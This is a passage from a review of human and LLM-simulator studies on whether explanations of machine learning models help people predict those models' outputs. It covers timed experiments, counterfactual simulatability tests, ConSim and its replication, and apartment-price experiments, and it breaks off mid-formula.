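The written task has an advantage over multiple choice, since nobody could describe a disease's typical patient correctly by guessing. However, somebody has to mark the answers. Two evaluators did so independently and agreed on 89% of them, and the researchers dropped the rest.

### When complexity changes the time but not the accuracy

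In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report the experiments with rules about aliens' food and medicine, in which newly defined concepts had a larger effect than repeated terms. They recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers, 150 for each of six experiments, and varied one kind of complexity at a time. Nearly all the effects were on response time. Each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, each extra line of rules about 1 second, and each extra term in a rule's recommendation about 2 seconds. No kind of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

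The instructions probably explain why more complex rules made workers slower but not less accurate. Lage and colleagues told workers to put accuracy first and speed second, so workers could spend longer on harder rules until they were sure. In pilot tests where the experimenters asked for quick answers or set a time limit, workers guessed instead. If the main experiment had measured only accuracy, it would have shown no difference between simple and complex rules. With a tight deadline, the differences might have appeared in accuracy instead of time.

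If several rules used the same combination of conditions, the experimenters could either write it out each time or define a name for it once and use the name. Unexpectedly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the name, perhaps because they had to look up its definition. Programmers usually regard named definitions as good style, so intuition doesn't reliably predict which explanation people can use fastest.

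The timings come from only 367 of the 900 workers, because Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two rounds of practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a question. These exclusions remove people who were clicking through to get paid, but they also remove the people explanations most need to help, those who found logical rules hard.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked each of 1,000 people to calculate the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network by hand, using a form that set out every multiplication and addition. Participants then saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output without a form for redoing the calculation. The researchers made up the data and balanced the questions so that guessing would be right half the time.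 They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried properly.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues predicted that the number of operations needed to run a model on an input would determine how long people took and how often they were right. This number can vary between inputs to the same tree. In their example, an input that follows a short path needs 17 operations, and one that follows a longer path needs 32. For all three models, people took longer when more operations were needed, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

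The comparison between logistic regression and the neural network shows the disagreement best. On the original input, people were about equally accurate with both models, with a four-point difference that was not statistically significant. But the neural network took them noticeably longer, sometimes more than half an hour. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that people could simulate both models equally well. On the changed input, people did no better than guessing with the neural network, so working through the arithmetic once gave them little idea of what the network would do with a different input.

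The low accuracy on logistic regression is surprising, since the form told people exactly what to do. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people never understood the task. If so, the scores partly reflect how clear the form was, and a better layout might change the ranking of the models.

### Faces that appear gradually

Biessmann and Refiano's experiment with happy and angry faces applied the timed approach to images. Each face appeared in ten stages, from 5% to 60% of its pixels, starting with the pixels that an explanation method had ranked highest. The 62 participants could answer "I don't know" at any stage. With ten photographs, three explanation methods and ten stages, each person gave 300 answers in about ten minutes.

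People were consistently most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by layerwise relevance propagation and then plain gradients. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. By the last stage, everyone recognised every face, whichever method was used to choose the pixels. The ranking by classifier accuracy varied, and plain gradients sometimes came out best.

The response times are harder to interpret, as the longer account in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) shows. People answered quickly when almost nothing was visible, because they could see that it was hopeless. They slowed down slightly at around 15%, then sped up again because they had already made up their minds and kept clicking the same button. A quick answer could therefore mean that someone had recognised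 the face at once, given up, or repeated an earlier answer. An ITR averaged over all ten stages would combine these three cases.

Showing the same photographs under all three methods also has a drawback, because someone who has already seen a face in full may recognise it from a few pixels the next time. The random order spreads this effect evenly over the methods, but the effect probably still makes them look more alike than they are.

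The classifier was also poor. It was right on about 59% of the faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right on 61%. Its accuracy unsurprisingly gave no clear ranking, and a better classifier might have agreed more closely with people. The study is therefore only moderate evidence against automated scores in general. The method that helped people most also seemed to lead them to repeat the classifier's mistakes more often when few pixels were visible. COVAR had a similar effect with the film reviews.

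### Timed studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use timing, now with a wider range of explanations. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares two ways of choosing similar examples to explain a classification. Participants judged whether the model was right, taking 12.9 seconds per item when the method chose examples by the features that mattered most and 15.7 seconds with the standard nearest-neighbour method. With both methods, they rated the explanations as more helpful when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is a problem for a tool meant to reveal errors.

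*SimXAI* (2026) compares two systems that explain a model in conversation, so the time measured is the length of the whole chat. Participants gave 227 correct answers with the newer system and 138 with the older one, TalkToModel, and their chats with the newer system were shorter on average. As with the film-review results, the comparison is clear because one system did better on both measures. Self-reported speed does not seem to be a good substitute for timing, because participants did not feel that the newer system responded faster, and their ratings of the waiting time slightly favoured TalkToModel, though not significantly.

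In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people saw explanations of an agent trained by trial and error and had to work out what goal it was pursuing. Those who took longer overall tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. With one of the explanation methods, correct answers took longer than incorrect ones. According to Schmidt and Biessmann's Proposition 3, faster and more accurate decisions indicate understanding. These results count against using the proposition to compare people, since the slower participants may have been more careful. It could still hold for comparisons between explanations if people are equally careful with each.

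Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Rules or Weights?* They asked 340 people to predict the outputs of small neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. Some participants saw a linear model that approximated the network, with a weight for each attribute, some saw a decision tree, and others saw a mixture of the two. Everyone did some trials with the explanation visible and others with it hidden.

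With the decision tree in view, people predicted 79% of the outputs for mushrooms and 75% for wines. When it was hidden, both figures fell to 64%. People who saw weights did about as well after the weights were hidden, when they still predicted 72% of the outputs for wines. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that a tree is easy to read but hard to remember, while people can absorb weights. A test that kept the explanation on the screen throughout would not have revealed this difference. In designs like the film-review experiment, one person alternates between conditions. If people learn something lasting from an explanation, they will also do better on the trials without it, and the experiment will underestimate the explanation's effect.

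Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how participants choose a strategy, based on how likely the strategy is to succeed and how long it takes. The model assumes that reading a number takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. When both kinds of explanation were available for wines, it predicted that participants would prefer following the tree, which would take about 9.1 seconds, to weighing up the attributes, which would take 11.1 seconds but be slightly more accurate. These times were not measured. But if people do choose strategies this way, giving them an additional explanation that is quicker to use could make them less accurate.

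### A checklist for a timed test

The following list combines the good features of these experiments with remedies for their problems.

1. **Ask for the right thing.** To test whether people understand the task model, tell them about it and ask for its output. To test whether explanations help with labelling, ask for the true label, and don't describe the result as understanding.
2. **Choose the items.** Use the same items in every condition, with texts of similar length. Balance the outputs, include enough of the task model's mistakes to analyse separately, and report its accuracy on exactly these items.
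3. **Include more than one control.** Besides a condition without explanations, show random highlights, and highlights that are useful for the task but don't come from the task model. It is even better to degrade the real explanation in steps, as Baer and colleagues did with heatmaps at four levels of correctness.
4. **Keep the amount of information equal.** Highlight the same number of words or pixels with each method, unless the amount is what you want to test.
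5. **Assign conditions at random.** Mix them within each person if the explanation only helps with the item on the screen. If people may learn something lasting from it, give each person one condition.
6. **Time only the task.** Hide the item behind a start button, and start the timer when the item appears. If there is a "don't know" button, analyse those answers separately, since they are often fast.
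7. **Give everyone the same instructions about speed.** Lage and colleagues' "accuracy first, speed second" is a sensible default for understanding. Payment per task encourages haste, so a bonus for correct answers may help.
8. **Screen people before they see their condition.** Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people in addition to the 340 they tested. If the screening questions are about the explanation itself, a confusing explanation will lose more of its weaker participants and look better than it is. Report how many people dropped out of each condition.
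9. **Run a pilot.** Slack and colleagues dropped their largest models after pilots showed how long people would take. A pilot also gives an idea of how many answers the experiment needs, and whether the items are so easy that every method scores close to 100%.
10. **Fix the analysis in advance.** Write down the predictions, the maximum time per answer and the rules for excluding people before collecting the data.
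11. **Report the parts as well as the total.** Give agreement, accuracy and time for each condition next to the ITR, with intervals that account for differences between people and between items. Show the results separately for items the task model gets right and wrong, and publish the individual answers so that others can calculate different scores.

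## Testing language models, and using them in place of people

The film-review classifier has only two possible outputs, so a person can reproduce one with a click. A large language model (LLM) can word its answer to a single question in countless ways, and the answer may draw on knowledge the person lacks. People have no hope of reproducing its text, so experimenters ask them to predict something narrower. Some researchers also use LLMs instead of human participants to predict a task model's outputs. These simulators are much cheaper, but they can score well for reasons that have little to do with the explanations being tested.

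### What to predict when the output is free text

The simplest approach is to ask the LLM only yes/no questions. Its output is then one of two classes, so agreement and mutual information can be calculated as before. Experimenters can also have people predict whether the LLM will refuse a request, or whether its answer will be correct.

Asking participants to predict whether the model will answer correctly suits questions that are too hard for them. Someone who can't solve an equation may still know that the model usually gets such equations right. Participants also can't match the model by solving the task themselves, which was the main shortcut in the film-review experiment. But if the LLM answers 98% of questions correctly, people can be right 98% of the time by always predicting success. Even someone who foresaw every failure would score only 0.14 bits per question, so experimenters need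 to include many more failures than ordinary use would produce.

Another difficulty is that an LLM, unlike the film-review classifier, usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore describes performance by a success rate, the probability of a correct answer to a given question. The randomness limits how well anyone can predict a single answer. Suppose the success rate is 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest. Someone who knows each question's success rate will predict 90% of the outcomes correctly and score 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Experimenters can run each question many times and ask people to predict the success rate instead, or at least report the highest achievable score.

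Another option is to show people the real output among several fakes and ask them to pick it out, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* suggests for tasks like summarising. With four candidates, guessing is right 25% of the time and a perfect score corresponds to 2 bits. The fakes are hard to write. If the explanation is that names are important, the fakes should leave out names, so that a person who believes the explanation can reject them. They must also match the real output in style, or people will spot the real one without using the explanation.

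### How well people anticipate language models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge which other questions an LLM will answer correctly after seeing it get some right or wrong. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them, but they often didn't match how the LLMs actually performed. More capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

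An invented example shows how this can happen. People trust a weak model with only 20 of 100 questions, and it gets 19 right. They trust a stronger model with 70, and it gets 60 right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses ten, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores −40. The stronger model can answer more questions correctly, but people are worse at judging which ones it will get wrong.

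Reading an LLM's explanation doesn't necessarily help people spot its mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged how likely an LLM's answers were to be correct. The experimenters scored these judgments by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. When participants read the LLM's standard explanations, their calibration error was much larger than that of the model's own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the LLMs' accuracy.

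People can learn to anticipate an LLM's failures better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 participants whether they would use an LLM for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5 Turbo's strengths and weaknesses and answered again for the same questions. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large relative to the differences between people. However, some of the gain may have come from practice, because no group repeated the questions without the lesson.

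The lesson also misled participants on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think that participants applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. The figures for individual subjects are very uncertain, because 20 questions covered about 15 categories.

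Such lessons may become less useful as models improve. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill required and identified the skills where a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who memorised that one weakness would fail to predict almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors, unless the rest followed some other pattern.

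People's sense of how difficult a task is is also an unreliable guide to whether an LLM will succeed at it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that linear classifiers can use an LLM's internal activity to predict whether it will succeed, before it writes anything. The difficulty reflected in this activity is specific to the model and differs systematically from human judgements. LLMs' own predictions are only partly reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), LLMs estimated their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the rest better than chance, but all were overconfident.

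### Predicting from a model's own explanation

LLMs can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and a counterfactual simulation test measures whether those explanations help people predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was a reasonable account of food in Casablanca, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

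The procedure has four steps:

1. The LLM answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another LLM writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. People decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each follow-up. They may fill gaps with common sense but must otherwise stick to the explanation.
4. The experimenters put the follow-ups to the first LLM and compare its answers with people's predictions.

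Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-ups for which a person could infer an answer from explanation $e$. For a follow-up $x'$, write $h_e(x')$ for the person's prediction and $o_{x'}$ for the LLM's answer. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x',x'')$$

where $\alpha$ measures how similar two follow-ups are. Precision is the share of correct predictions. Generality is high if the explanation covers very different questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", though neither need be precise. Across explanations, the two scores were practically uncorrelated.

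Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test predicted the models' answers to yes/no questions about general knowledge. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without seeing an explanation. The LLMs answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, someone who knew the true answers could have predicted about 76% of the LLMs' answers without reading any explanation.

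To check whether the explanations affected the workers' predictions, the experimenters took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the workers were using the explanations and not just their own knowledge. But an explanation can influence people's predictions without making them better than they would have been without it.

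People's opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide. The correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how precise it was was only 0.01. Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, because different raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.39. Training an LLM to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

### Extending the test to summaries and medical advice

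*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to free text by splitting each explanation into separate points. For news summaries, a point might be that the summary should include the key event or a quotation. A new article counts only if it contains all the items named in the points, and precision is the share of those items that appear in the LLM's summary of it. For medical advice, the experimenters look for the patient's details in the new question and for the suggested actions in the new answer.

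Students checked the points for GPT-4 Turbo. For summaries, precision was 0.81 when the LLM wrote its explanation first and 0.89 when it wrote it afterwards. For medical advice, it was 0.51 and 0.59, respectively. The explanations of summaries were also more general, scoring about 0.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.26 for medical advice.

The high score for summaries is less impressive than it looks, because almost any competent summary includes the key event. A better test would compare that score with the score for a list of points people expect before reading any explanation, or for an explanation from another model. The low score for medical advice doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were false. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone with chest pain during exercise, whom an LLM might advise to warm up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a supplement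 high in caffeine, the advice should change, but the original explanation could still be an accurate account of the original advice.

This version of the test also drops the prediction step. The students only check whether certain points appear in two texts, on the assumption that a reader would expect each point to carry over from one to the other. This makes free text manageable, but it measures the LLM's consistency with its explanation more directly than a person's understanding of the LLM.

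Hong and Roth did ask people for predictions, and their study included the no-explanation baseline that the other studies lack. The average gain of 2 points described earlier depended on how the experimenters produced the follow-up questions. When LLMs wrote them freely, people correctly predicted 53% of the answers both with and without explanations. When the follow-ups came from fixed kinds of edit, such as adding a relevant fact or replacing a word with a near-synonym, accuracy was 67.5% without explanations and 71.5% with them. With 28 participants, that difference is only suggestive.

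Participants also wrote down their reasons. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up. But a persuasive detail could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, but the model did not call it dangerous.

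### Language models as judges

In all of these studies, an LLM also did some of the work in place of people. Whether it is a good substitute depends on the work. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as much as people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, agreement between the LLM and people was slightly higher than agreement between people on summaries (0.61 and 0.54) and slightly lower on medical advice (0.65 and 0.74). Both tasks are mainly reading comprehension, which LLMs are good at.

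Experimenters shouldn't mix results from human judges with results from LLMs used in their place. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found a precision of 80% on yes/no questions, using human judges. On a second task, where an LLM chose the better of two replies, it used GPT-4 as the judge and found a precision of 89%. The LLMs being explained answered the yes/no questions more accurately, so the paper concludes that explanations aren't necessarily more precise on easier tasks. That may be true, but the difference in precision may come partly from the change of judge.

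LLM judges were a much worse substitute for people in Hong and Roth's study, where the task was to predict answers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker LLM judge, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people. On the items that people also judged, the LLM judge's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

Explanations may have raised the judges' accuracy partly by making them more willing to answer, rather than by improving their predictions. The judges could decline to infer an answer, and declined questions probably counted as wrong, since the weaker judge's accuracy on one type of yes/no question was only 40.5% before it saw an explanation.

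*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses only machine judges. Three small LLMs, the task models, answered questions about a passage or stated that the passage didn't contain the answer. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to 1,204 follow-up questions about the same passages, first without an explanation and then with one. The table shows the increase in the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

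| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most influential sentence of the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten by an LLM | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

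Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most, and a sentence copied from the passage helped more than reasons written after the answer. Making the evidence more fluent removed most of its benefit. A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave a similar ranking for the explanations of Llama's answers.

In the most informative test, the judge saw one model's reasoning while predicting a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised correct predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Roughly three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama. For example, the reasoning might include the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which would help anyone predict that a competent model will decline to say when the office was founded. Using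 another model's explanation is an easy and valuable control, and it would work equally well with people as judges.

### Trained programs before LLM simulators

Researchers tested explanations on machine learning models before LLMs were good enough to follow instructions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, in which a small model receives the same information as a participant in a planned study. The experimenters train one model for each kind of explanation and compare the models' accuracy on new items. If a model can't learn to answer from an explanation, people probably can't either.

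They tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, as in Hase and Bansal's study, on tables of personal data. The second was deciding whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The third was detecting whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training the model. Besides LIME and Anchor, the explanations included SHAP, which divides the output among the features, and GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

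| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the flaw in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
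| | Outputs only | 67% | 41% |

The programs scored highest with the explanations that helped people most, but they were far more accurate than people. Small differences between the programs' scores also didn't reliably predict how people would do. In the second task, the program scored slightly higher with SHAP than with no explanation, but people scored lower. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend SimEvals only for choosing which explanations to test on people, and only where the gap between the programs' scores is large.

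The first task is the weakest evidence because the program and the people were tested under different conditions. The program was given an explanation of the output it had to predict, which allows label leakage, whereas Hase and Bansal hid explanations during their forward test. The human figures also appear to combine Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests. The other two comparisons are more convincing because the experimenters ran their own human studies and gave people the same information as the program, although there were only 20 people per condition.

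A related approach trains a student model to imitate the task model and checks whether explanations help it learn. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) applied this to models that translate German, French and Arabic into English. They built maps of which source words had influenced each translated word into an untrained student's attention mechanism, which determines which words the student draws on. Maps based on the original model's attention were among those that improved the student's translations most.

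The student also receives these maps during testing, and the experimenters compute them using the translation the student is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised and use the scores only to rank methods. They also found that the most helpful maps were those that another network of the same type could most easily reproduce. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which format suits this type of network, and a person might rank the same maps quite differently.

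### ConSim and its replication

LLM simulators need no training, because the experimenter can put the whole test into a prompt. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used them to compare explanations based on concepts. A concept here is a pattern in a classifier's internal activity, which the experimenters describe by the words that activate it most. The classifiers sorted short biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The test has three phases:

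1. The simulator reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It sees examples with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each example.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations, since these could leak the label.

The score measures how well the simulator's answers agree with the classifier's. Baselines leave out the explanations, or both the explanations and the examples. In some runs, the experimenters replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" so that the simulator couldn't just classify the text on its own.

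Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Three simulators produced similar rankings of the explanation methods, and two of the methods usually did worse than no explanation. Explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden, and made no detectable difference when the names were visible. Poché and colleagues concede that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

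*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a replication also led by Poché, examined both situations. It tested four newer simulators on equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier outputs, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Yet simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they saw only the task description and class names, without examples or explanations.

Let $a$ be the simulators' agreement with the classifier on items it gets right, and $b$ their agreement on items it gets wrong. Then $0.5a + 0.5b = 0.7$, and since $a$ is at most 1, $b$ is at least 0.4. The simulators therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Perhaps many of these texts were ambiguous or had doubtful labels, so that any good reader would make the same "mistakes".

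Changing the score doesn't solve this problem. With two classes, a simulator with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ would have 0.24 bits of mutual information with the classifier's outputs even after conditioning on the true labels. Only comparing the simulator with a baseline shows that it has learned nothing about this classifier.

Three kinds of explanation (concepts, influential words and written reasons) improved only slightly on the matching baselines for three of the four simulators, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, two methods had the same average score of 0.712 but gave different concepts for dentists. One used words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while the other gave "scholarship" and "professor" as a concept that counts against the class. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.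 Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The replication added a fake explanation method whose "concepts" were the names of the classes. For a text that the classifier labels Class_0, it would give the concept "surgeon". From this the simulator can learn what Class_0 means, but not how the classifier recognises surgeons. The fake method still beat every real one. A real method could also rank higher by using words that reveal the class names.

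These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. A much larger model might be better at using an explanation to predict a weaker classifier's mistakes, but it would also be better at solving the task by itself, so it might need the explanations even less. Finding out whether a better simulator removes the problem would require running the baselines again.

### Screening designs before a human study

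A simulator can help find faults in a test before people take it. If it scores highly without explanations, people may too, and the experimenter should choose harder or less familiar items. If the explanation alone reveals the output, the experimenter should change the design, whatever the simulator's other scores. Experimenters can also try hundreds of follow-up questions on an LLM to find those that are trivial or impossible to answer.

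Using a simulator to choose between explanations requires more caution. The simulator should predict clearly better with the real explanations than with no explanations, with only the class name, or with explanations taken from another model. The ranking of explanations should also hold across several simulators and random selections of items. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including extra cases where the task model is wrong and using new or difficult tasks that the simulator is unlikely to have learned in training. It also makes sense to give a small group of people some of the same items and compare their predictions with the simulator's item by item, since the two can score similarly on average while giving very different answers.

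An explanation's failure to help is easier to interpret with a trained program than with an LLM. If a program trained on thousands of examples gains nothing from an explanation, the explanation probably contains little usable information. An LLM, however, may ignore an explanation that would help a person. Neither kind of simulator can show that people will be able to use an explanation, because people have limited memory and patience.

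Simulators also can't provide a meaningful response time for calculating an information transfer rate (ITR). Experimenters can calculate the mutual information between a simulator's predictions and the task model's outputs, but the simulator's response time depends on the hardware, the length of its answer and how many other requests the server is handling. A faster server could double the simulator's bits per second without changing its predictions.

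There is no fixed rate for converting machine time into human time. A typical ConSim prompt has about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which a person would need about six minutes to read and an LLM can process in a moment. An experimenter could estimate human times from reading speed and the number of mental steps, as Rawshan and colleagues did in their model of how people choose strategies. But such estimates don't account for when people skim, reread or give up, so the experimenter has to time people if speed is part of the claim.

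## Whether people who can predict a model use it better

People using a model can usually see its output and have to decide what to do about it, so they rarely need to predict it for its own sake. For these uses, a replication test is informative only if people who can predict a model also make better decisions with it, following it when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong.

Researchers have often assumed that people who can predict a model use it better. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a good mental model, meaning a user's own idea of how the system works, enables the user to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives the rationale for simulation tests, which is that an explanation is useful insofar as it lets someone reproduce the task model's behaviour on new inputs.

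### The argument from prediction to understanding

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because, in their view, it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. The reasoning is roughly that someone with this understanding can work out what the model will do with a new input, whereas guessing fails over many items. So if a person keeps predicting correctly, the best explanation is that they know how the model works. The strength of this argument depends on how well the experimenter rules out other explanations, such as people solving the task themselves.

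Another defence is that being able to predict a model is part of understanding it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition from Speith and colleagues, on which people understand something if and only if they have one or more abilities related to understanding, ranging from recognising the content to designing it. Baer and colleagues follow the same account and count prediction among these abilities. On this view, people who predict a model well have some understanding of it by definition. But it doesn't follow that they can also use the model well, because that is a different ability.

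Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, similarly separates "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that people can replicate a process without understanding it, even if every step is visible. It compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. The people who worked through a neural network's arithmetic for Slack and colleagues were in a similar position, since they did no better than guessing once the input changed.

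Baer and colleagues make the weaker claim that prediction is a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve people's decisions in practice if it can't help them predict a model in a controlled setting where they have no other knowledge to rely on. This is more plausible, but it has exceptions. Vaughan and Wallach describe a teacher evaluation system that relied only on students' test scores. A school administrator who learned this could sensibly give the ratings less weight without being able to predict any of them.

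### Where prediction and understanding come apart

People can predict a model's outputs from surface regularities without knowing how the model produces them. Vaughan and Wallach recount a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying. Asthma raises that risk, but hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where most did well, so one model learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk. Suppose the model also usually rated elderly patients as high-risk. A doctor who noticed this might predict most of its outputs from age alone and never suspect the rule about asthma. If 5% of patients had asthma, someone could mispredict the output for every one of them and still match the model on 95% of patients.

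People can also know a model's rule and still predict its outputs badly. In the apartment-price experiments described below, some people saw a model's complete formula, with eight coefficients. They had all the information needed to calculate its outputs exactly, though few people can add up eight products in their heads. Their guesses were further off than those of the other groups, including people who saw no formula.

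People who can predict a model on familiar items may not be able to predict it on unusual ones. In the same experiments, people who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would lower its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment because it had three bathrooms. It didn't, so their guesses were too low. People may expect a model to be sensible in the ways a person is. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related finding by Vafa and colleagues that people are good at guessing how another person will do on one task from their performance on another, but bad at making the same kind of guess for language models.

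A defender of replication tests can reply that these problems come from the choice of test items. To catch the doctor who relies on age, the experimenter could show pairs of patients who differ only in whether they have asthma and ask which one the model rates as higher-risk. The experimenter could give a calculator to participants who know the rule but can't do the arithmetic, or ask them only whether the output would go up or down. The test can also include unusual items along with ordinary ones.

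This reply is largely right, but people have to suspect that a shortcut exists before they can write an item that defeats it. Nobody would have thought of pairing patients by asthma without first seeing or guessing the odd rule. And no choice of items can show what people will do when they can see the output and are free to ignore the explanation.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested the link between prediction and use in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression.

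Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The experimenters varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether people saw its coefficients or only its output. This gave four groups, and a fifth group in the first two experiments had no model. The two-feature formula was

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

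The eight-feature model kept these coefficients and added six more. The experimenters chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same output after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between groups on those apartments therefore came from the way the model was presented.

In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments with the model's outputs and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would output, saw the actual output, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If $m$ is the model's output, $u_m$ the person's guess at it and $u_a$ the person's estimate of the price, then

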